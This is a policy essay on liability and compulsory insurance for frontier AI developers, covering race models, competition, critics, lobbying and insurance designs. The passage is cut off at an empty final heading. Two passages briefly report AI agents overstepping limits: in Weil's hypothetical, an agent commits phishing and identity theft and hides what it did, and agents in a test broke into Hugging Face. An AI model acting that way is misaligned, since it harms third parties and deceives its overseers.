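The other argument for a smaller field is that competition makes developers careless. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor. With fewer competitors, the company might be more willing to wait.

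*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this pressure. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c − s* wins, so a team can get ahead by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at *1 − e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

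Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If one of *n* teams cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*. Each extra win is worth *se* to the team, which is the difference between a safe win of its own and an equally safe win by a rival. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely. The gain and the loss balance when

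*se/μ = 1/n*, so *s = μ/(en)*,

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. More teams mean less safety because each team is less likely to have won anyway, and so has less to lose by cutting corners.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models a race in more detail. In the model, labs are moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Going faster gives a lab a better chance at a commercial prize but leaves less time for safety research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them, yet each lab considers only the part of the added danger that it bears.

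The table gives the probability of catastrophe for different numbers of labs. The 2013 model's figures are calculated with *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, which makes skimping on safety very tempting.

| Number of labs | 2013 model, nobody's capability known | 2013 model, everyone's capability known | Gan's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 53% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 4 | 75% | 80% | 81% |
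| 5 | 80% | 83% | 81% |

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan's 75% for three labs is an assumption he takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The important result is that a large reduction in risk requires going down to two labs. Going from five labs to four lowers the risk by at most five percentage points. In Gan's model, it doesn't lower the risk at all, because the labs are already putting as much computing into research as the model allows.

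More teams can even be safer when each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', and capability matters much more than skimping on safety. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With *μ* at 5 and *e* at 0.5, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives a 3% risk with two teams and 1.3% with five. They still conclude that fewer teams are safer in most situations, and they recommend encouraging teams to merge.

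A merger can turn two close rivals into one team, whereas an insurance mandate would probably exclude a poorly funded lab that was already behind. In the version of the 2013 model where everyone's capability is known, the leader's safety depends only on its lead over the runner-up. If three labs have capabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and *e* is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 whether or not the weakest lab takes part.

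Reducing enmity can lower the risk of disaster more than reducing the number of teams. With three teams, unknown capabilities and *μ* at 1, halving enmity (*e*) from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 67% to 33%, while removing one team cuts it only to 50%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technology and agreeing on common aims, all of which the existing labs could do without any of them leaving the field.

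Experimental evidence also suggests that a lab's position matters. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that human participants developed AI less safely when they fell behind. If labs behave the same way, excluding those that trail might remove some of the most reckless competitors, though even in a race between two companies, one is usually behind.

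### The survivors could keep racing

Gan compares these races with a common rule that sets one pace for every lab. The common rule cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 6%, while going from three racing labs to two cuts it only to 53%, because the two remaining labs still compete for the prize and still count only part of the danger they create. Each would accept a month's delay only if it reduced the total hazard by at least 5 percentage points, whereas labs choosing a pace together would accept it for a reduction of 0.25 points.

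Gan's result that more labs mean more risk also holds if he changes his assumptions so that every additional lab brings its own danger instead of sharing a fixed total. Each lab may then slow down as the number grows, but the total risk still rises in all the cases he calculates, from one lab to five. However, his model assumes that the labs are identical and that each keeps its own computing power. In reality, the remaining labs could rent an excluded lab's chips and hire its researchers, which would speed up their own work.

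Restraint by one company doesn't solve the problem either. If only one of Gan's three labs slowed to the common pace, the other two would slow only a little, and the risk would fall from 75% to 57%. His model suggests that the White House accord of September 2026 won't slow the race, because it commits the companies to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives a more hopeful result. It models two profit-seeking companies that watch each other's progress while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. The danger grows as the best model gets further ahead of that knowledge, and a disaster would end both companies' profits. If the danger is low, both companies race. If it is high enough, the leader pauses until safety knowledge or its rival catches up, without any agreement or government order. Between those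 levels, either outcome is possible. Restraint is harder to sustain when the companies can hide their most capable models for a time before releasing them.

That gives a possible reason to prefer a small field, since it may be easier to watch one rival than four. But Fudenberg and Koh don't model larger groups, and their results depend on the danger as well as on what each company can see. In their model, two companies can still race to disaster. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI spoke in favour of slowing frontier development. To slow down, they will have to trust or check one another, no matter how many small labs an insurance mandate removes.

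The fixed cost of safety research is another reason to expect more of it from large companies, but the evidence Trout cites from other industries is mixed. A 1986 study by Farber and Martin found that more concentrated industries invested more in pollution control, but later work contradicted it.

The drug industry shows that many competitors can coexist with strict safety standards. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says drug companies compete intensely and face strong pressure to reach the market quickly, but rarely race to the bottom on safety. It credits regulation, liability and buyers who prefer proven medicines. The comparison is imperfect because an unsafe drug harms the company's own customers, whereas a cyberattack by an AI agent can harm someone who never bought anything from the developer. Still, regulators check a new drug before it goes on sale, regardless of how many companies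 compete.

### Would the excluded work stop?

Excluding a lab reduces the danger only if no one else carries on the same work under weaker rules. An American mandate would be most effective against a lab that needs American investors, computing and customers. It could also reach foreign developers if the law made insurance a condition of selling in the United States. A lab that trains and sells its models outside the country could ignore the requirement.

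*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 research programmes in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. People who dismissed safety concerns ran several of these programmes. The count overstates how many could replace an excluded frontier lab, because training a frontier model is so expensive, but one or two well-funded programmes would be enough to replace it.

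Someone harmed by a foreign developer might win a case in an American court and still collect nothing. If the developer has no American assets, the claimant needs a court in another country to enforce the judgment. Weil says a treaty requiring countries, particularly the United States and China, to enforce each other's tort judgments would do much to solve this, but he doubts it is feasible. Without such a treaty, a lab could escape both liability and the duty to insure by moving abroad.

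If an American mandate reduced the number of domestic labs from five to three, but the two excluded labs reopened abroad, all five would still be racing. The three at home would face the cost of liability, while the two abroad would face less of it than before. If the American labs then hurried to keep ahead, the mandate could make the race more dangerous. If the excluded labs couldn't find chips or investors abroad, only three labs would be racing. The outcome depends less on how many labs the law excludes than on where else those labs can get money and computing power.

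An international agreement would help only if every country enforced it. McCluskey expected some countries to allow "fly-by-night" insurers to sell policies that wouldn't pay for much of the harm. A legislature can refuse to recognise such policies, and Trout would accept only insurers with a high rating for financial strength. These standards protect the countries that apply them, but they don't make a foreign government apply them to its own labs, especially if it sees the insurance requirement as an attempt to hold its industry back, as McCluskey feared China would.

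Open-weight models provide another way to continue the work. The developer that publishes the weights can still be liable. *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (Choi, 2026) argues that giving software away creates no immunity, because charities and other givers also have to take reasonable care. But suing the developer doesn't retrieve the copies people have already downloaded. Anyone with suitable computers can modify and run them, including a group that couldn't have paid for the original training or for insurance. McCluskey thought such copies were unlikely to be more intelligent than the original but might be more dangerous, because reckless hobbyists would make them act more independently.

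Publishing weights can also speed up rivals and lead to harm for which the publisher wouldn't be liable. In an example from Weil, Meta releases a model, and Chinese labs learn enough from it to move closer to the frontier. OpenAI then feels pressure to move faster, takes less care and releases a system that causes harm. Meta contributed to the harm, but no court would plausibly make it pay for OpenAI's decision. Weil therefore thinks open releases may need direct regulation.

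Openness could slow the race if every lab published its discoveries immediately. None could then get ahead, and Gan calculates that they would slow to the same pace as under his common rule. But real labs publish late and keep some of their research private. Their publications also reach foreign competitors, which his model leaves out.

Governments could also continue developing AI. Weil warns that liability loses much of its force if a state takes over AI development, and that private labs may be unable to keep out hackers working for a foreign government. That government could steal a fully insured lab's model and keep developing it, and no insurer or court in the lab's own country could stop the work.

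## What would a smaller field cost, and who objects?

Critics of AI liability often say it would leave the industry to its richest companies. Some mean because of damages and insurance premiums, and others mean because of the cost of complying with regulations, which a company bears even if it never loses a lawsuit.

### The critics and the laws they have in mind

In *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier objects mainly to the number of state laws. American legislators were considering more than 1,000 AI bills when he wrote. Large labs have compliance teams to track differing state rules, but smaller ones may not have the budget. Frazier also discusses liability, including a Rhode Island bill that could hold even a careful developer liable. But he doesn't argue that small labs would be unable to pay damages, and he doesn't mention insurance.

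*The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) defends the Rhode Island bill, which Weil helped to design. He imagines a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and hides what it has done. The developer would pay if neither the user nor anyone who had modified the model could reasonably have foreseen this.

Weil replies to Frazier that strict liability doesn't give companies a different list of precautions to follow in each state, because they owe damages regardless of the precautions they took. That answers most of Frazier's objection. States could still disagree about when a developer has caused a harm, as van der Merwe and colleagues say they have about gun makers' role in mass shootings. Frazier's objection would also apply to an insurance mandate if each state set its own minimum cover.

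In *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, a 2023 post on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the law professor Eugene Volokh considers what could happen if people sue AI developers for careless design after a chatbot's false claims damage their reputations. Such cases are expensive to defend even if the developer wins, and juries may wrongly decide that a safer design was feasible. Volokh thinks AI companies might therefore be unable to get insurance. The richest could insure themselves, but new competitors might stay out of the market. Developers might also make their models say less about real people, so users would lose accurate information along with the false.

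Volokh also replies that every lawsuit over a defective design puts the same burden on new firms, yet American law doesn't exempt makers of driverless cars to encourage innovation. One argument for treating libel differently is that a car crash does more serious harm than a false statement. That argument doesn't support an exemption for the mass deaths and destroyed infrastructure that the catastrophe proposals cover.

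Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, makes the most direct argument about competition. In *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*, the firm warns of a "liability cartel", a small group of companies rich enough to survive constant lawsuits. Many startups don't employ a lawyer. The firm wants lawmakers to consider caps on damages and a time limit on claims, partly to lower insurance costs for small developers. It also wants courts to presume that the user, not the developer, is liable for what a prompt produces.

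The firm has a financial interest in these rules because it invests in startups, and its AI investments have included Mistral and xAI. It says its funds last 10 to 20 years, so it would lose money if unsafe products turned the public against AI. That gives it a reason to want some liability, but strangers would still bear any damage its companies couldn't pay for. The presumption about users also wouldn't help in a case like the break-in at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents were in a test and no customer had prompted them.

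Dean Ball objects on historical grounds. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* describes how American judges and scholars expanded strict liability in the mid-20th century, expecting companies to buy insurance and compete on safety. Instead, Ball argues, lawyers pursued the wealthiest plausible defendant, and insurance became scarce. Medical malpractice premiums rose 30% a year between the late 1970s and early 1980s, and some towns could no longer get insurance at all. He also cites a jury that awarded $289 million to a groundskeeper who blamed his cancer on the weedkiller Roundup, although the US Environmental Protection Agency considered it an unlikely cause. Appeals reduced the award to $21 million.

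Ball's history is good evidence that liability can make insurance expensive, but not that liability favours rich companies. If lawyers pursue the wealthiest defendant, a poor firm has less to fear. Ball also does not reject insurance for AI. In the second part of his Hyperdimensional essay, he considers protecting companies from lawsuits if they follow industry best practices. A startup with a new method could ignore those practices and rely on its liability insurance instead. For catastrophes, he suggests that a collective scheme like the nuclear industry's may be a long-term solution.

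Lyons (2025), in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, says that large companies can more easily afford lawyers and insurance, so a few of them would end up controlling AI. But his main examples are rules for businesses that use AI to make decisions about people, such as Colorado's law on discrimination and New York City's on hiring. Much of the cost he describes comes from testing and audits.

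| Critic | Law in question | Who bears the extra cost | Role of insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frazier | differing state laws on liability and safety | labs without compliance teams | not discussed |
| Volokh | libel suits over careless design | new competitors | may be impossible to get |
| a16z | lawsuits over misuse, and rules for developers | startups | damages caps would lower its cost |
| Ball | the growth of American tort law | nearly everyone, through scarcer goods and higher prices | failed in the past, but may suit catastrophes |
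| Lyons | rules for businesses that use AI in decisions | startups, nonprofits and small firms | easier for large firms to afford |

None of the five examines a requirement that frontier developers insure against catastrophe. Their arguments apply only partly to such a requirement, because it would cover few companies and its main cost would be the premium.

### What changes when there are fewer labs

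Liability can raise the price of AI in two ways. Weil expects customers to pay part of the cost of harm through higher prices. If liability also drives out competitors, the remaining labs can charge more because they face less competition, an increase unrelated to harm.

A standard economic model shows the size of the second effect. Identical firms each decide how much to sell, and demand falls steadily as the price rises. The price is then

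*c + (v − c)/(n + 1)*,

where *c* is the cost of serving one more customer, *v* is the most that any customer would pay, and *n* is the number of firms. Suppose a subscription costs a lab $40 to provide and the keenest customer would pay $100. Five labs would charge $50 and two would charge $60.

Businesses that can't insure their use of AI could also lose out, even if every frontier lab survives. CSIS suggests that a lack of insurance could slow the adoption of AI more than it slowed the adoption of earlier technologies. Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament quoted by Tech Policy Press, warns that small European companies may back away from AI if cover becomes too expensive.

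A smaller field would also make fewer separate attempts at safety. If each of five labs independently has a 20% chance of discovering an important safety method, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%. With two labs, it is 36%. But labs read the same papers and hire from the same group of researchers, so they often succeed or fail together, and losing one matters less than in this example. Weil points out that safety research benefits everyone, including competitors, so labs tend to do too little of it. A richer lab could do more research than the one it replaced, but it might pursue only one approach.

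The last drawback of a smaller field is that more customers depend on the same model. Suppose someone invents an attack that has a 10% chance of working against any given model. On average, it affects 10% of customers however many labs there are. But with five equal labs, a single failure affects a fifth of customers, who can switch to another model. With two, it affects half, and there is a 1% chance that the attack works against both models, leaving no safe one to switch to. If a fifth of hospitals lose their computers, they can send patients to other hospitals, but perhaps not if half do.

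| Number of equal labs | Price of a subscription | Chance that at least one finds the safety method | Customers affected if one model fails | Chance that the attack works on every model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $50 | 67% | 20% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 4 | $52 | 59% | 25% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 | $55 | 49% | 33% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | $60 | 36% | 50% | 1 in 100 |

The table overstates the probable effect of an insurance mandate because it treats the labs as equals. A lab that can't pay the premium probably has few customers and a small research staff, so its exit would at first have little effect on prices or the risk of widespread failure. The loss would be larger later if the lab would otherwise have grown into a serious competitor.

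### Labs too important to go bankrupt

If hospitals, banks and the armed forces all depended on one of two labs, a government might not let a court put that lab out of business. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, judges sometimes limit a company's liability for very large harms because they consider "enormous" liability unfair or bad for society. Congress can also protect companies from liability, as it did in 2005 for gun makers whose products are used in crimes.

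Owners who expect to be rescued have less reason to pay for safety. Suppose a lab is worth $200 billion to its owners and has a 1% chance each year of a catastrophe that would cost more than that. Halving the chance would cost $800 million a year. If the owners expect to lose everything in a catastrophe, the precaution saves them an average of $1 billion a year, so it is worth buying. If they instead see a 50% chance that Congress would limit the lab's bill to $50 billion, the average saving falls to $625 million a year, which is less than the precaution costs, so they don't buy it.

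A government can keep the service running without rescuing the owners. A bankruptcy court can let a company continue to operate while its shareholders lose their investment, and shareholders who expect that still have a reason to care about safety. But a government in a hurry might protect the shareholders too.

### Is it a subsidy to let poor labs take risks?

In response to the worry about innovation, Weil argues that if a developer doesn't have to pay for the harm it may cause, other people bear the risk without compensation. He calls this a "poorly targeted implicit subsidy". If AI brings benefits that developers can't charge for, he would have the government reward the developers with grants, tax credits or prizes.

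In the earlier example of two labs, this hidden subsidy was worth $180 million, the expected harm that the lab with $1 billion left potential victims to bear. Compulsory insurance at a fair price would raise that lab's bill from $20 million to $150 million, of which $50 million would pay for safety work. A grant of $130 million would leave the lab as well off as before, and would cost the public $50 million less than the subsidy cost potential victims.

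The comparison is less favourable if insurance is expensive, since doubling the premium would raise the required grant to $230 million. Victims would at least have an insurer to pay them, and taxpayers would know what they were spending. Weil's reply is convincing as an argument about efficiency, because the hidden subsidy gives most to labs that are both dangerous and poor, whether or not their work is useful. Ramakrishnan doubts that any agency could target a replacement precisely, which is a reason to expect mistakes, but the hidden subsidy isn't targeted at all.

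### Political power has no price

Grants and prizes do less to address the worry about power. A few companies that control the most capable AI could decide who may use it, which political questions it will answer and what governments must offer to get access. Even if each company paid for every injury it caused, it would still have that power.

Courts can't hold labs liable for most of the harm a smaller field would cause. Weil accepts that tort law can't address election interference or political disinformation, because no individual victim could bring a claim. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that rich labs may be able to influence tort law across many courts and legislatures. An insurance mandate that left only the richest labs in the field could therefore make its own repeal more likely.

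A prize can reward a safety discovery, but it is harder to reward a company just for being an alternative to its rivals. A government could give grants to challengers, but it would then choose which ones to fund and might prefer those that do what it wants. Competition law deals with private power more directly, although it can't create a new lab.

Letting poor labs operate without insurance isn't a good way to spread power either, because it exposes people to risks they never agreed to. It also does little good unless one of those labs grows strong enough to challenge the leaders, which can happen quickly, as Anthropic's growth since mid-2025 shows. A law requiring $20 billion of cover in mid-2025 might have removed one of OpenAI's strongest competitors, while a $500 million requirement almost certainly would not have. How much a mandate would concentrate power therefore depends on how much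 cover it requires and whether a lab has time to grow before it needs all of it.

### What the established labs have lobbied for

Established labs could gain from a rule that removed a competitor. In the price model, losing one of five equal labs raises each survivor's profit by 44%. Strict liability would have to add $10 to the $40 cost of each subscription before the survivors were worse off than without the rule. The real gain would be much smaller, since the excluded lab would probably be a minor one. Even so, the possible gain is a reason to check whether the large labs have asked for heavier liability.

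OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have protected frontier developers from liability for killing or seriously injuring 100 or more people, or for causing more than $1 billion of property damage (Munis 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). The protection would have applied only to developers that published their safety plans and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. The Future of Life Institute's model bill uses similar thresholds to make developers strictly liable.

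The protection applied only to models that had used more than $100 million of computing, according to Quartz (2026). It would have covered the largest labs and any newcomer that spent as much, but not developers of cheaper models.

Anthropic opposed SB 3444, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". In May, OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the bill's liability protection and had backed the bill for other reasons (Miller, *It's just a bill*, 2026). That statement is hard to reconcile with a spokesperson's defense of the bill's general approach in April. Both companies then endorsed SB 315, the Illinois law on safety frameworks and audits. The governor signed it on July 6, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026).

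Anthropic has not asked for strict liability either. In a 2024 letter about California's SB 1047, it accepted that a developer should share liability for an actual catastrophe if the developer's safety plan fell short of best practices and that shortfall contributed to the harm. This is close to ordinary negligence law. Weil objects that best practices may not be good enough.

Other large companies have mainly fought regulation. PYMNTS reported that Meta and IBM opposed New York's safety bill, arguing that it would burden small developers, although its sponsor said it covered only companies spending at least $100 million to train a model. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) describes a trip on which a dozen congressional aides met executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia and other companies that want Congress to override state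 AI rules. An override would remove liability only if it also covered lawsuits. The White House has separately asked Congress to stop states from penalising developers for other people's misuse.

Some opponents of monopoly think the large companies are trying to escape liability, not impose it on smaller rivals. On the podcast *Organized Money*, Dayen and Stoller (2026) sum up what the AI giants want as "All the money in the world, and absolutely no liability." That is too sweeping a description of Anthropic, which opposed the Illinois protection, but none of these companies campaigned for strict liability. They probably expect it to cost them more than they would gain from having fewer competitors.

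Their lobbying is weaker evidence of their views on compulsory insurance, because none of these campaigns was about it. A rich lab that opposes strict liability might still accept an insurance mandate if it could count its own assets towards the requirement while smaller competitors had to pay premiums.

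## Which designs keep the pressure for safety without closing the field?

How a legislature writes an insurance mandate affects which labs it excludes. The hypothetical new lab has $600 million to spend over two years, including $250 million for computing. A fixed requirement of $2 billion in cover would probably shut it out. Other designs would let it in, though some would do so by leaving more of the risk with other people.

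### Who must insure, and for how much?

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, estimates that the United States has five to ten frontier developers. A law can identify them by the models they train, as California's SB 1047 would have done, or by the size of the company. In a separate paper, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) favours rules based on the company. The choice matters most to new labs. A model-based duty applies to a new lab as soon as it trains its first large model. A duty limited to companies that spend, say, $1 billion a year on AI research would exempt that lab, but third parties would bear the risk if it found a cheap way to train a dangerous model.

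A fixed limit also creates a sudden jump in cost. Suppose the law requires $2 billion of cover from any lab whose largest training run exceeds 10²⁶ operations, and none from other labs. At the earlier estimate of $140 million for a run at the threshold, going from 10% below it to 10% above adds about $28 million in computing costs. It also adds a premium of $120 million to $200 million a year, assuming an insurer is willing to sell the policy.

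Trout suggests that if the mandate applies to smaller developers, the required cover could grow with their activity. For example, the law might require cover equal to twice a lab's yearly computing budget, up to $2 billion. The new lab spends $125 million a year on computing, so it would need $250 million of cover, at a premium of $15 million to $25 million. The premium would rise without a jump, by 12 to 20 cents for each extra dollar of computing, until the lab reached the full limit at a computing budget of $1 billion.

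But a lab's budget is a poor guide to the harm it could do. If the new lab caused $2 billion of damage, its policy would pay only $250 million. The insurer would still have reason to watch the lab closely, because insurers told Trout they give disproportionate attention to policies above about $100 million. Weil would instead tie the required cover to a model's dangerous capabilities. That follows the risk more closely, but a small lab with an unusually capable model would have to buy the full cover at once.

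### A broad mandate or a narrow one

The number of companies that must insure matters as much as the coverage limit. Trout describes a bad mandate as broad and shallow. It would require many developers, and many businesses that use their models, to carry about $100 million of cover for a wide variety of harms. Insurers could exclude catastrophes, and a policy from any insurer would satisfy the mandate. He expects that several insurers would compete for this business, that some would underprice policies to win customers and collect claims data, and that most would wait to learn about the risk from losses instead of studying it first.

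Such a mandate would do the most damage to companies far from the frontier. At the usual rates for technology companies, $100 million of cover costs $300,000 to $3 million a year. That would be negligible for OpenAI but could exceed the revenue of a startup that builds an app on someone else's model. In return, the public would get policies that excluded the worst accidents. The main benefit would be clearer coverage, since insurers would probably remove AI risks from their ordinary policies and cover them separately.

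Trout prefers a narrow and deep mandate. Only the few developers at the frontier would have to insure, and only against specified catastrophes, with coverage limits of about $2 billion or more. The policies could not exclude critical infrastructure failures, the effects of AI agents spreading through the economy, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. The insurer would need a financial strength rating of A or better from the rating agency AM Best. With that much money at stake on a few customers, the insurer could not safely wait for claims data, so it would have to model the risk and press for precautions beforehand.

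This version affects almost no AI companies, so it is much better than the other for competition in the wider industry. But it is worse for a new lab trying to reach the frontier, because the lab has to pay much more.

### Why captives favour the largest firms

A company with a captive insurer saves an outside insurer's markup, shares less information with outsiders, and can buy reinsurance (insurance for insurers) directly. It also avoids an independent judgment of its safety. Trout expects the captive to go along if its parent wants to take more risk than other insurers think wise. He also opposes letting a lab satisfy the mandate simply by holding enough assets.

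Captives also raise premiums for labs that can't afford one. Suppose five labs each have a 1% chance a year of a $2 billion claim. One insurer covers them all and holds $2 billion in capital, enough to pay one full claim, and its investors want an extra 5% a year for risking that money. Each lab then pays $40 million a year, half for expected claims and half for its share of the investors' extra return. A lab insured separately on the same terms would pay $120 million. If the three richest labs leave to form captives, the other two must split the extra return on the same $2 billion, and their premiums rise to $70 million each.

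Rich labs would want to leave the shared fund. A company with plenty of idle cash can set aside $2 billion at almost no extra cost, so it can insure itself for little more than the $20 million of expected claims. Barring captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they cover, keeps the rich labs' premiums in the fund. But sharing saves money only if the labs are unlikely to fail together. If one flaw in a technique the labs share caused two catastrophes in the same year, the fund's $2 billion would have to pay for both.

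A ban on captives helps a newcomer only where a shared insurer exists. Without one, no lab could meet a $2 billion requirement.

### How nuclear power companies share the cost

The United States solved a similar problem for nuclear power with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which combines compulsory insurance with a limit on liability. The owner of each nuclear site must buy $500 million of liability cover from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies that is the only seller. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025. That is 0.22% of the cover, a small fraction of the rate insurers would want for frontier AI.

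If an accident costs more than $500 million, the owners of all large reactors share the excess equally. Each owes up to about $158 million per reactor, and the 95 reactors in the scheme would supply about $15 billion. A 5% surcharge can bring the total, including the first $500 million, to about $16.3 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) adds that owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor per year, so collecting the full amount would take almost seven years. The industry owes nothing above $16.3 billion, and Congress decides whether to compensate the remaining victims.

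The scheme has worked for the accidents it has faced, all of them small by this standard. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. No accident has cost enough to trigger the charges on other reactors, so nobody knows how readily the owners would pay. The limit may also be too low for the worst accidents. According to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, the Fukushima disaster in Japan has caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public, while the American limit for a similar accident at three reactors would be $47.8 billion.

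The main advantage for a company entering the nuclear industry is that it pays nothing toward the $15 billion until there is an accident. But the owner must be able to pay when asked, and a company with one reactor and few other assets might be unable to. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation*, a 2004 review by Congress's audit office, examined the insurance requirements for reactors owned by limited liability companies. These companies raise the same concern as an AI lab housed in a thinly funded subsidiary.

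The Act also scales cover to reactor size, with a large jump at 100 megawatts. A reactor below that size needs between $4.5 million and $74 million of cover, depending on its capacity and how many people live nearby, and its operator owes nothing after an accident elsewhere. A single 100-megawatt reactor needs the full $500 million, and its operator must also contribute after accidents elsewhere. One policy of at most $74 million would cover a planned design with six 77-megawatt reactors, or 462 megawatts in all. An AI rule with a threshold would need to count a company's models and affiliates together, or a lab could split its work to stay below the threshold.

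New types of reactor may have trouble getting insurance even when the requirements are smaller. Rispoli (2026), in *Insuring Small Modular Nuclear Reactors*, warns that insurers have limited capacity for nuclear risk and that developers who don't approach them early could face significant obstacles. He works for an insurance broker, which gains when developers seek advice early, but an unfamiliar design is clearly hard to insure in a specialised market with one seller.

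### Should AI copy the nuclear model?

Trout's 2024 plan for strict liability, which is based on the Act, makes only the developer liable and caps what it owes. He argues that if a chipmaker, a cloud company and a developer could all be liable for one catastrophe, each would need its own policy, and insurers would have to commit capital three times to the same risk. Making only the developer liable lets insurers put that capital behind one policy and saves legal fees. The cap limits the largest possible claim so that insurers can sell the policy. He also argues that a cap far above $200 billion would make developers scale back their work without making them more careful.

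Weil objected that the Act suits nuclear power because regulators know how to make a reactor safe, whereas nobody can write equivalent rules for very capable AI. He therefore wants developers and their insurers to carry the risk of catastrophe, but a cap on liability leaves the public to bear any losses above it. He thinks the nuclear model makes sense only if the purpose of liability is to compensate victims rather than prevent harm. By 2026, however, he was citing one part of the Act, the charges on all reactors, as a model for sharing the cost of larger AI harms among developers.

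The main disagreement is about the liability cap, which helps rich labs most. Suppose a catastrophe costs $50 billion and the cap is $16 billion. A lab with $1 billion in assets loses $1 billion with or without the cap. A lab with $100 billion owes $50 billion without the cap and $16 billion with it. A low cap therefore removes liability that only a rich lab would have paid. A cap of $200 billion removes much less of it, because few labs could pay more than that.

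Equal shares would also work badly in AI. Raising $15 billion takes $158 million from each of 95 reactors, but it would take $3 billion from each of five labs, which is five times the amount that would bankrupt the new lab. If shares were based on spending on computing, the new lab would owe less than $85 million, or about $12 million a year over seven years, because it spends less than 0.6% of what Anthropic alone spends.

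### An insurer owned by the labs

The labs could also supply the missing cover by forming a mutual, as Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist propose in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026). The mutual would enforce safety standards, and its members would review one another's incidents and jointly fund safety research. Dattani and Kvist co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an insurance business where Trout works, so all three have a commercial interest in a larger market for AI insurance.

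A mutual insurer has no outside shareholders and returns its surplus to members, so Trout expects lower premiums than an ordinary insurer would charge. He also says most of the well-known cases of insurers making an industry safer involved mutuals. Members know the technology, and each loses money when another is careless. They could lend the mutual their engineers, which would ease the shortage of experts outside the labs.

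Nuclear operators formed their own mutual to insure their property. Its members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants. Through the institute, operators can evidently be strict with an established peer. In one case Trout describes, a utility ignored the institute's warnings, so the institute took the warnings to the utility's board and the federal regulator. The chief executive and another senior manager lost their jobs as a result.

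Established labs that run an insurance mutual might be too strict with a new lab. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist take their model from the fire insurance mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick. But OpenAI could gain customers if a rival lab couldn't get insurance, whereas a Philadelphia homeowner gained nothing if a neighbour couldn't. If the law required every lab to insure and the mutual were the only insurer, established labs would set the price a competitor had to pay to operate.

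The existing members could keep a newcomer out without openly refusing it. They could set safety standards that suited their own methods, take months over an application, or ask for a large contribution to the starting capital. Five equal members would each put in $400 million to raise $2 billion. A sixth would reduce the annual premium in the earlier example from $40 million to about $37 million, but saving $3 million a year is a weak reason to admit a serious competitor. The members' engineers would also see the newcomer's test results and perhaps its plans.

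Independent staff could set premiums by a published formula, with a right of appeal to the state's insurance regulator. New members could pay in their share of the capital as they grew. Competition law already restricts cooperation between rivals, and Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, says that labs want to cooperate on safety but fear breaking the law. An exemption that let them share safety research would do little harm to competition, but letting them agree on a rival's premium would remove the newcomer's main protection.

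### A pool that insurers must join

If the labs failed to form a mutual, Trout would have the government threaten to create a joint underwriting association, a pool in which insurers collectively cover a risk that none will take alone. He calls the mutual the carrot and the pool the stick, because he expects the pool to charge substantially more and probably spend less on preventing accidents. He still considers the pool an excellent second best.

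A pool that insurers are required to join may be better for a newcomer than a mutual. Insurers don't compete with the labs, so they have no reason to favor established ones. But the pool would be a monopoly, which would give insurers a reason to overcharge, so the state would need to regulate premiums. Insurers might also recover their losses by charging other customers more, such as people who insure houses or cars. A newcomer would be safest if both existed and it could buy from the pool when the mutual's price was too high.

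A single insurer also works better under strict liability. Courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with the usual practice in its industry. Trout points out that an insurer covering every lab can keep claims down by making sure that practice stays undemanding. Under strict liability, the insurer pays for the harm whether or not the lab was negligent, so it has a reason to fund better safety methods.

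### Selling the risk to investors

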